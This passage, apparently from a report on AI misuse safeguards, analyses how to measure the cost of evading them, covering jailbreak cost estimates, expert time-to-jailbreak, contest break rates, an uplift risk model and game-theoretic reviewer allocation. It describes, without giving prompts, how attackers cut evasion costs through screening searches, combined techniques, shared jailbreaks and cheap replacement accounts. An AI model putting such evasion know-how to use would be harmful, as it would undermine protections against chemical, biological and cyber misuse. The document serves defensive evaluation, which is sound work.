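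This figure is a lower bound on the average an attacker would have to spend, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the true share were exactly 0.3%, an attacker would have a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 333 combinations. The bound also depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. If the team had tested twice as many and still found nothing, the bound would have doubled with no change in the safeguards. The two models have the same bound, even though one may be far harder to break than the other.

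All these figures cover only the charges for using the models. They leave out the attacker's time and the work of building the toolkit, so FAR.AI recommends using them to compare models rather than to estimate what a real attack would cost.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures how long its testers take to break a safeguard. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests respectively.

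The testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, but the time varied widely.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight and closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Reporting a single time to break a model's safeguards can therefore mislead. A developer who reported only the five hours for biological misuse would hide the fact that the same model withstood attack for only ten minutes elsewhere. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards and finds only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack.

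Measuring time accounts for skilled work, which FAR.AI's dollar figures omit, but the result depends on who does the work. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, and Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". With one team and one successful search per model, luck could explain some of the difference between 30 minutes and five hours, but it is less likely to explain a fortyfold gap.

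### From one attempt to two hundred

A developer can also convert Gray Swan's break rates per attempt into a cost. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

The table applies this to Gray Swan's November 2026 results for two models, on tests of help with chemical and biological weapons.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
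|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 77% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 96% | over 99.9% |

On this arithmetic, a 1.4% break rate offers little protection against anyone with a free afternoon. But attempts are not independent. As with the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, some targets are much easier to break than others, and some attackers are also much better at it. Suppose 2% of attackers have a method that works 70% of the time and the other 98% have nothing that works. The average rate is again 1.4% per attempt, yet after 200 attempts each, only 2% of the attackers have succeeded. In general, if $p$ varies, the average chance of success is

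$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k ,$$

so putting the average rate into the simple formula gives a figure that is too high, or at best correct.

Gray Swan's contest totals also suggest that attempts are not independent. They cover 4,508 red-teamers who made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. That is an average of about 1,260 attempts per person, and if attempts were independent, practically anyone who made that many would have broken something. Only 1,179 people (26%) did. Participation in contests is usually very uneven, which weakens this evidence. If most people sent about ten messages and left, roughly three-quarters of them would have no break even if attempts were independent. However, the successful contestants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that once people find something that works, they keep using it.

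The simple formula's estimate can also be too low for one persistent attacker, because people learn from refusals and improve their later attempts. A test that sends only single messages doesn't measure this improvement. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compares success rates for single messages and whole conversations. The difference ranged from 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to 55 points in the opposite direction for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer can't infer one rate from the other.

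The price of an attempt also matters, and developers can raise it. According to Gleave, account bans currently add little to the price because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. He suggests requiring a deposit, for example $500, before a customer can use the newest model. If the developer banned each account after 20 suspicious attempts and kept the deposit, 200 attempts would take ten accounts and $5,000. The attack success rate would stay the same, but the evasion cost would be much higher.

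### Better tools lower the cost

Evasion cost depends on the attackers' tools, though not on the mix of past attacks. FAR.AI's estimates show this by including a less efficient attacker who skips the screening step and runs the full test on every combination. The model, safeguards and techniques are the same, and only the search procedure differs.

| Model and search procedure | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
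|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, no screening | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Screening is an obvious trick that takes no knowledge of AI, and it cuts the cost to between a fifth and an eleventh.

Expertise makes an even bigger difference. The red-teamer who chose 500 combinations found 385 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 231 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 6 and 13 times as many as random search found from twice as many combinations. On average, it takes about 16 random combinations to find one that breaks Grok 4.5 and 56 to find one that breaks Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 of the expert's combinations. Gleave attributes part of this to common sense, such as combining different kinds of technique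 instead of doubling up on one. Once someone builds that judgment into a tool, people who lack that judgment can benefit from it too.

The measured cost of breaking a safeguard is proportional to what the developer charges for the model. If the developer halves its prices, the measured cost also halves, even if neither the attackers nor the safeguards change.

A cost estimate therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker, just as a success rate needs a description of the attacks. In Lucas's terms, evasion cost is closer to structural than the 90/10 mix in an old log, but it can still change. Davies says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods every time defenders have made progress.

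The ranking of models looks more durable than the dollar amounts. Across the five domains and the two models that FAR.AI broke, the expert's success rates fell in almost the same order as those of random search (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that an expert exploits the same weak points more effectively but does not find new ones. This supports using the leaderboard to tell which models need work most urgently. The ranking may not hold under adaptive attacks, however, because static and adaptive tests ranked two defenses, PIGuard and Progent, in opposite orders.

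### The first attacker and the next

Inventing a jailbreak and copying one are different jobs. If the first attacker spends $F$ on finding it and each later attacker spends $R$ on obtaining it and getting it to work, the average cost over $N$ attackers is

$$\frac{F + (N-1)R}{N} .$$

If the first of 1,000 attackers spends 14,200 dollars to break a safeguard and each of the others spends 5 dollars, the average cost is about 19 dollars per attacker. A safeguard that is expensive to break the first time can therefore stop few people if the first attacker publishes the method.

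The Institute's fortyfold difference compares the time a later attacker needs with the time a first attacker needs. Its testers broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. They needed seven hours to break the later model, for which they had to develop a new attack. The comparison still shows progress, because the newer safeguards presumably stopped the attacks that were public at the time. But if someone had posted the new attack online, the next person might have needed only minutes, until the developer blocked it.

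FAR.AI's prices also leave out most of the cost of inventing the jailbreaks. Other people had already devised the building blocks of some of them, and anyone could find those with about fifteen minutes of searching.

However, developers look for widely circulated jailbreaks and block them, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public attacks to work less well. They adapted most techniques before using them because they thought the underlying idea would keep working after a particular wording was blocked. A later attacker therefore needs little effort just after publication and more once the developer responds, and the increase is larger for people who can only copy the attack than for people who understand why it worked.

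The first attacker may also prefer to keep a jailbreak secret. Gleave compares jailbreaks for the best-protected models to zero-day exploits, which use software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. Both are valuable partly because few people have them, and publishing one prompts the developer to fix it. Jailbreaks for weak safeguards are easy to replace, so their owners have less reason to keep them secret. If that is right, making a safeguard harder to break also slows the sharing of jailbreaks, but it makes the developer less likely to learn that someone has broken the safeguard.

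Developers have begun to consider how much effort a later attacker needs to use a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, has proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks that resembles the one security teams use for software flaws. The grade depends partly on how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, along with its scope and how much capability it gives the user (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). An attack that anyone can paste into a chat window would presumably rate as more serious than an equally powerful one that needs specialist software. The harm from either would depend on who wants to use it and what they could do without it, which an estimate of the effort required doesn't include.

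### What the prizes reward

Much of the evidence on how hard safeguards are to evade comes from contests, where organizers choose which attacks to reward. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, all for prompt injection against AI agents. Kahn (2026) explains in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that companies worry about prompt injection because they now let agents browse the web and act for their customers. But skilled contestants who work on prompt injection have less time to look for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical weapons. Reports of those jailbreaks could therefore become rarer during the contest even if the safeguards have not improved.

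How long a model goes unbroken also depends on how many skilled people are trying to break it. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in the first competition, in September 2024, could break the weakest models within minutes and usually the strongest within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents require more technical skill, and fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. With fewer people searching, a model can go unbroken for longer even if breaking it takes no more effort than before.

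Recording how many hours contestants spend, as well as how many breaks they find, would correct for some of this. A model that survives 2,000 hours of skilled attack has passed a harder test than one that survives 20. Recording hours would not correct for who enters the contest. Prize money attracts people willing to hand over a working attack, but people who would rather keep one for their own use have no reason to enter.

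## From evasion cost to expected harm

A safeguard that takes eight weeks to get past might stop almost everybody or almost nobody, depending on how long people are willing to work and how much the AI model would help them once they got through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines evasion cost with estimates of both to calculate expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In Lucas's terms, the paper's approach is structural because it starts from attackers' time and chances of success instead of a log of past attacks.

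Their example concerns novices, who have little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice who works for more than two weeks on causing large-scale harm counts as having made an attempt.

### How long the safeguards hold people up

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests representative of what a novice would need to ask along a plausible route to harm. They withhold the requests from the team that builds the safeguards so that the team can't tune the safeguards to them. Red-teamers then try to get the AI model to answer the requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer would be). For each red-teamer, the developer plots an evasion-cost curve, which shows the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

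The red-teamers can take the requests in any order and start with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. Clymer and colleagues call choices like this conservative because they make the safeguards look weaker than they are. For the same reason, they want red-teamers who are more skilled than novices and are paid more for breaking the safeguards.

The developer tests account bans separately. Banning red-teamers during the main test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try. For example, if a red-teamer spends five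 weeks on the requests and would have lost six accounts, each of which takes half a week to replace, the total time is eight weeks.

Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend. The trend's shape matters as well as its height. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak spends a long time on the first request and very little on the rest. If every request needs a new method, the total time keeps growing with each request.

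### The uplift model

To turn the curve into expected harm, the developer needs the following quantities:

- $a$, the number of attempts per year, and $D$, the expected damage from a successful one;
- $f_T(t)$, the distribution of the time $t$ that attackers put into an attempt;
- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$, the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds with no AI model, with the AI model before safeguards, and with the AI model after safeguards;
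- $Q$, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time when nothing blocks them;
- $E(r)$, the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests.

The expected harm without the AI model, and with the protected one, is

$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt, \qquad R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

and the uplift is the difference:

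$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}} .$$

The paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, but by the paper's definitions this should be $p_{\text{none}}$. With $p_{\text{pre}}$, the subtraction would compare the protected AI model with the unprotected one, and the uplift would usually be negative.

The evasion-cost curve enters through $p_{\text{post}}$, which has to satisfy

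$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

for every number of requests $r$. With the unprotected AI model, an attacker makes $r$ requests in time $r/Q$ and then has a certain chance of success. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance, but later by $E(r)$.

### An invented case

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year. They invest 4 weeks in half of the attempts, 12 weeks in 40% and 40 weeks in 10%. Each week raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points for someone working unaided and by 0.5 points for someone using the unprotected AI model. Getting past the safeguards takes 8 weeks and only has to be done once, after which the AI model answers everything. Novices work unaided if they would do worse with the protected AI model. Setting $D$ to 1 gives the expected number of successes instead of expected damage.

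| Time invested | Share of attempts | No AI model | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 12 weeks | 40% | 1.2% | 6% | 2% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 4% | 20% | 16% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.108 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The uplift is 0.432 without safeguards and 0.152 with them, so the safeguards remove about two-thirds of it. They completely protect against the 4-week group but barely slow the 40-week group. The 40-week group makes only a tenth of the attempts but accounts for 0.16 of the 0.26 expected successes.

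These figures assume that every attacker needs exactly 8 weeks, but $E(r)$ is a random variable. If half of the attackers needed 2 weeks and half needed 14, the average would still be 8, but the expected successes would rise to 0.32. This is because attackers who need 14 weeks can work unaided instead, so the 6 extra weeks reduce their successes by less than the 6 saved weeks increase the other half's. A developer who puts only the average red-team time into the model will therefore underestimate the risk.

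Now suppose the 12-week group responds to the safeguards by spending 20 weeks. Evasion takes 8 of those weeks, which leaves 12 for useful work, so their chance of success is 6%, the same as with no safeguards. Expected successes rise from 0.26 to 0.42, and the uplift roughly doubles, from 0.152 to 0.312.

Whether they would do this depends on why they planned on 12 weeks. If that is when their savings run out, they will stop then regardless of the safeguards. But if they thought a 6% chance was good enough to act on, they will keep going until they have it. Both reasons produce the same $f_T$ before the safeguards change, so we can't use past data on how long attempts last to tell them apart.

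### Would the assumptions survive a new safeguard?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. To compare safeguards with the model, however, a developer also has to know which assumptions would still hold after the safeguard changed.

The first assumption is that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks. A stricter safeguard won't make this false, since it can only slow people down. A looser one might, and so might a more capable AI model behind the same safeguard.

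The second assumption, that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, is much less safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarizes the paper, says that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will increase after deployment. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) gives an economic reason for the number to change. In this framework from the research organization RAND, people compare the value of a dangerous capability with the cost of acquiring it. Raising the cost mostly affects those who were nearly indifferent, and lowering it gives more people a reason to try.

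*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a six-parameter model to estimate the chance that somebody acting alone causes an epidemic. Righetti assumes that when AI makes success more likely, the attempt rate doubles for people with a science or engineering degree and for people without one, but stays the same for biologists with doctorates. At the model's central values, the estimated risk with AI would be roughly 40% lower if the first two rates had also stayed fixed.

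In the invented case, suppose the AI model attracts five more attempts a year, with the same mix of time invested. Expected successes rise to 0.39 and the uplift to 0.282. A developer who set $a$ to 15 to be cautious would still underestimate the uplift, at 0.228, because the formula uses the same $a$ with and without the AI model, which raises the baseline too. The developer needs a separate value of $a$ for each situation.

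In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, and all three can differ with and without AI. They also warn that if AI agents carry out whole attacks at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on what the agents can do rather than on how many people want to attack.

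Third, Clymer and colleagues treat attempts as independent. Correlation between attempts doesn't by itself change the expected number of successes, since ten attempts with an average chance of 2.6% give 0.26 either way. But attackers who share jailbreaks change one another's chances. If somebody published a method that cut the 8 weeks to 1, expected successes would be 0.49, close to the unprotected figure. If Gleave is right that people tend to keep rare jailbreaks secret, the likelihood of such a publication depends on the safeguard.

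The fourth assumption is that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This leaves out any loss of answer quality caused by a jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that this loss shrinks as AI models become more capable. The assumption also leaves out fear of being caught, which could matter more. Identity checks may take an hour to get around and still deter someone who would have spent 8 weeks on a jailbreak. A developer who replaced a filter with identity checks could therefore see both the measured evasion time and the number of attempts fall.

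The fifth assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. Real attackers can skip the questions that the filter blocks most reliably and get those answers elsewhere, including from other AI models. The availability of other models also affects the baseline. Suppose a rival's AI model is easy to break and adds 0.3 percentage points a week. Then $p_{\text{none}}$ is three times as high, and expected successes are 0.324 without the developer's own AI model and 0.364 with it. The uplift is only 0.04, although the world is more dangerous than before. Several developers could each report a small uplift by counting the others' AI models in the baseline. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework accounts for other developers' behavior through the concept of "marginal risk".

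The sixth assumption is that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more. But an attacker who has spent 8 weeks on a jailbreak that the developer may soon block has a strong reason to ask everything at once, and faster blocking strengthens that reason. Clymer and colleagues suggest setting the daily number at an upper limit, which is reasonable as long as the limit allows for such a rush.

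The formulas also require $f_T$, the willingness to invest time, to be the same in every scenario, which the list of six doesn't mention. Some attackers might invest less time once the safeguards improve, and others more. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyzes a race between an attacker and a defender to find a flaw in a system. As the defender gets better at finding flaws, an active attacker may at first work harder to keep up, and gives up only when the defender is good enough. Attackers could respond to better safeguards in the same way, and a moderate improvement would then prevent less harm than the formulas predict.

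### Where the numbers come from

Red-teaming supplies $E(r)$. Experts estimate $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $Q$ partly from capability tests, but these mostly show whether an AI model can do something, not how much it helps a person. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure that help directly, by comparing people who use an AI model with people who use conventional tools. In the uplift model, this means measuring $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ at the study's duration.

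The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial of this kind in 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. About five people in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, compared with about four (5.2%) in the group with AI. With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a modest effect in either direction.

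Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these results. The median forecast was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. A developer who took $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{pre}}$ from the median forecasts would have concluded that AI more than doubled a novice's chances. The trial is good evidence of how wrong a survey can be, but it is a poor guide to what AI models can do now, because they have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

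Trials cannot measure how many people will try to evade a safeguard or how long they will persist, because the participants are not attackers. Developers usually have to ask experts for estimates instead. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested whether panels of AI models could replace human experts in such surveys. The panels came close to the human medians on chances of success but diverged from them on the number of attackers and attempts per attacker. This disagreement suggests that the quantities most likely to change with the safeguard are also the hardest to estimate, though it doesn't show whether the panels or the experts were wrong.

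Other surveys collect only estimates of the overall risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. Each estimate combines attempts, persistence and success in one number, so a developer can't separate these factors to work out how a different safeguard would change the risk.

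The historical record is thin. Righetti estimates the attempt rate among biologists with doctorates at 0.3 per million people per year, with a range from 0.03 to 3. Foiled and abandoned plots often go unrecorded. For one poison, public sources imply about one American incident every three years, while some experts Righetti consulted believed more than ten people a year intended to use it.

To estimate persistence, Righetti combined case studies of terrorist plots, data on how terrorists prepare, and a survey, then checked the result against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. Of the people who put in a month of effort, an estimated 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, and 8% for twelve (range 2% to 30%). Persistent attackers account for most of the risk. Among people with a science or engineering degree, the survey's median answers imply that 85% of those who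 succeed in the laboratory would have worked for at least six months.

This is the closest thing to an estimate of $f_T$ from real attackers, and Lucas's objection applies to it directly. The people in the case studies decided how long to persist based on their chances of success and their alternatives at the time. Righetti suggests that many give up on biological weapons because there are easier ways to attack. If AI improves attackers' chances, they may persist longer, and if a safeguard then reduces those chances, they may not go back to giving up as early as before.

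Past policy changes could show how attackers' persistence and number of attempts respond to safeguards. A developer might introduce identity checks in some countries before others and compare the results, as Ayres and Levitt did with Lojack. This could work for fraud, where attempts are common. For mass harm, there would be almost no attempts to count, and the result of a single safeguard change would still have several possible explanations, as it did when attackers switched from technique A to technique B.

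### When a simpler model does better

Clymer and colleagues describe their version as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That is true if the alternative is to guess, but a structural model can do worse than a crude rule, as the forward-looking models did in Estrella and Fuhrer's comparison.

Suppose the developer in the invented case has slightly misjudged who the attackers are, and 20% of them instead of 10% invest 40 weeks, while 40% instead of 50% invest 4 weeks. The uplift is then 0.272 instead of 0.152. Moving one attacker in ten from the least persistent group to the most persistent changes the uplift almost as much as having the whole 12-week group work for 20 weeks. No existing survey or historical dataset could rule out an error of that size.

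Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the 22 experts at a workshop doubted that the available data justified more complex models. A model with five parameters has ten pairwise correlations, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models set them all to zero, which is rarely realistic because unusually capable people also tend to be unusually persistent. A detailed model can therefore give precise answers that depend heavily on guesses, while a coarser one is more stable.

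A developer can sometimes rank two safeguards from their evasion-cost curves alone, without the uplift model. If one safeguard takes longer to get past than the other for every number of requests, attackers have a lower chance of success against it however long they work. It is therefore the better choice for any $f_T$, provided that attackers' numbers and persistence stay the same. The developer needs the uplift model when the curves cross, or when it has to show that risk is below a fixed limit.

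Anterola and colleagues represent safeguards even more simply, with a single number for each way of releasing an AI model, which they multiply by AI-enabled harm. They estimate that public access to a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. To bring this below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They say the multipliers are their own unsourced estimates, and they treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check. But even an audited multiplier is reduced-form, because it combines the safeguards' effect with how attackers behaved when it was measured. In the invented case, the safeguards leave 35% of the uplift if attackers carry on as before and 72% if the 12-week group works for longer, so a multiplier measured before attackers respond would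 be about half the correct value afterwards.

### Reporting a range over responses

Since nobody knows how attackers will respond, a developer can calculate the result for several plausible responses and report them all. This is most useful when the developer is choosing between safeguards. Suppose the alternative to the 8-week safeguard gives attackers nothing they can reuse, so every week of using the AI model takes another week of evasion. An attempt of any length then has half the chance of success it would have with the unprotected AI model.

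| Attackers' response | Expected successes, 8 weeks once | Expected successes, time doubled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 12-week group gives up | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 12-week group invests 20 weeks | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Attempts rise from 10 to 15 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts 8 weeks to 1 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

If attackers don't respond, the 8-week safeguard looks slightly better. Across the responses, it is never ahead by more than 0.02 and falls behind by as much as 0.22, so the developer can choose the second safeguard with some confidence without knowing how attackers will respond. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several models at once. Models that give different estimates of the damage may still show that the same measure helps most, and for many decisions that agreement matters more than the exact figures.

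This range differs from the intervals that risk models usually report. Righetti estimates the annual chance of an epidemic caused by one person at 0.15% without AI help (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1% with it (0.15% to about 13%). These ranges come from Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for each parameter, so they show how uncertain the parameters are. But a simulation of the uplift model that used the same draws of $a$ and $f_T$ with and without the AI model would not include a response. The developer has to add the response to the model before simulating it.

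Newer risk models partly do this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a general method in which experts estimate the chance of each step in a scenario. A Bayesian network, which shows which variables depend on others, can then combine the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and lets the number of attackers and how often they attack change with AI. But its prediction of more successful attacks holds only if defenses don't improve.

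Jackson and colleagues criticize most current models for describing one likely attack against one assumed defense at a single moment, while real attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so they can't represent a safeguard that changes attackers' behavior and then changes in response. Modelers can represent this feedback by adding time steps or by simulating individual attackers and defenders, but both approaches add parameters that nobody has measured. The alternative is to keep the model simple and update it often, but Jackson and colleagues say the field lacks the staff and money to do so.

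Which estimate in the range the developer should use depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest upper estimates for enforcing a risk limit, whereas rougher estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguard to improve first. Clymer and colleagues warn that developers who are too cautious and keep raising false alarms will burden themselves unnecessarily. If the limit on uplift were 0.2 expected successes a year, both safeguards in the table would meet it if attackers did not respond, but each would exceed it under at least two of the attacker responses. The second safeguard does worst when the number of attempts rises, so a developer who chose it would learn most from better evidence about what makes people start an attempt.

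## Designs based on game theory

A developer can try to derive attackers' response from their goals, rather than listing several possible responses, and choose a safeguard with that response in mind. Economists call this kind of problem a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied markets in which one firm sets its output before another. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and picks its best reply. In security, the defender leads and looks for the strategy that leaves the least harm after the attacker replies.

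### Committing first

In an invented example, attackers have two routes to harmful help from an AI model. A successful attack is worth 10 to them on the first route and 4 on the second, and it harms the public by as much as it benefits the attacker. An attack fails if one of the developer's reviewers checks it. Until now, the reviewers have checked 60% of requests on the first route and none on the second. An attack has therefore been worth 4 on average on either route, and attackers have split evenly between them.

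The developer then hires more reviewers, enough to cover one route completely. Half of the attacks in its log used each route, so it divides the reviewers evenly. If attackers keep splitting evenly, the average loss per attack will be

$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 10) + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 4) = 3.5,$$

down from 4. But an attack is now worth 5 on the first route and 2 on the second. Attackers who notice will all take the first, and the loss will be 5. The developer has hired reviewers and made things worse, because coverage of the more harmful route fell from 60% to 50%.

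Let $x$ be the share of first-route requests that reviewers check, which leaves $1-x$ for the second route. An attack is then worth $10(1-x)$ on the first route and $4x$ on the second. An attacker takes the larger of the two, and the larger is smallest when they are equal:

$$10(1-x) = 4x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \tfrac{10}{14} \approx 0.71 .$$

The loss is then 2.86 on either route. If the developer had replayed the old log, it would have put every reviewer on the first route and forecast a loss of 2. Attackers would have moved to the second route, and the loss would have been 4.

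The reviewers have to pick requests at random so that an attacker who knows the 71% figure still can't tell whether a particular attempt will be checked. The developer can therefore publish the percentages without helping attackers, whereas publishing the details of a filter would help them.

This approach works less well if attackers can try again. Someone stopped with a weapon at an airport checkpoint can't try again the same afternoon. But an attacker who makes ten attempts on the first route, where reviewers check 71% of them, has a 97% chance of getting at least one through. The figure of 2.86 is a loss per attempt, so to limit the loss per attacker, the developer also has to penalize failed attempts, for example with bans that are hard to get around.

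### Attackers who make mistakes

Quantal response is a model of people who usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. If option $i$ is worth $U_i$ to an attacker, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}} .$$

The weight $\lambda$ measures how strongly differences in value affect the choice. When $\lambda$ is zero, attackers choose at random, and as it grows, they approach a best response. Under the even split, the routes are worth 5 and 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, 82% of attackers take the first route, and the loss is $0.82 \times 5 + 0.18 \times 2 \approx 4.45$.

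Analysts can estimate the weight by finding the value that makes people's observed choices most probable. With two options this comes down to

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(\text{share choosing 1} / \text{share choosing 2})}{U_1 - U_2},$$

so a developer that saw an 82/18 split when the gap was 3 would estimate 0.5. The old log in the example is useless for this. Both routes were worth 4, and any weight would have produced an even split. The developer needs data from a period when one route was clearly better.

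A developer without such data might borrow a weight from elsewhere. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments with human subjects in security games typically find weights between 0.5 and 2. But the weight multiplies the payoffs, so it depends on their units. If a developer measures gains in cents instead of dollars, the same behavior gives a weight one hundredth as large. A borrowed weight therefore means little unless the payoffs are on the same scale.

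The table shows the loss per attack under four ways of dividing the reviewers. The last two are the best choices for a developer that believes the weight is 0.5 or 0.1.

| Review on first route | Attacks split evenly | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.72 | 4.45 | 5.00 |
| 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 78% | 2.66 | 2.68 | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.39 | 3.52 | 4.00 |

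Compared with the 71% rule, a developer that assumes a weight of 0.5 gains only 0.1 if the assumption is correct and loses about 0.26 if attackers make no mistakes. Assuming a weight of 0.1 is riskier, because the developer would expect a loss of 2.39 but incur 3.52 if the true weight is 0.5.

### When motives matter

The 71% rule gives the same loss in every column because an attack does 2.86 of expected harm on either route. This holds whatever attackers want, so the developer needs to know how much harm each route does, but not why attackers would choose one over the other.

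The developer can sometimes do better by using what it knows about attackers' motives. Suppose the harms are still 10 and 4, but the attackers are fraudsters who value the routes at 4 and 10, so they prefer the less harmful one. If reviewers check 30% of requests on the first route and 70% on the second, a fraudster's expected gain is 2.8 on the first route and 3 on the second. Fraudsters who respond perfectly take the second route, and the expected harm is 1.2. But if the developer is wrong about their motives and they want to cause as much harm as possible, they take the first route and the expected harm is 7.

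The plan can also fail when the developer is right about motives. Since 2.8 and 3 are nearly equal, 48% of fraudsters with a weight of 0.5 would take the first route, and the average harm would be 3.96, worse than under the 71% rule. Attackers' mistakes can add substantially to the loss unless the attackers want exactly what the developer fears, in which case mistakes can't push the loss above the guaranteed figure.

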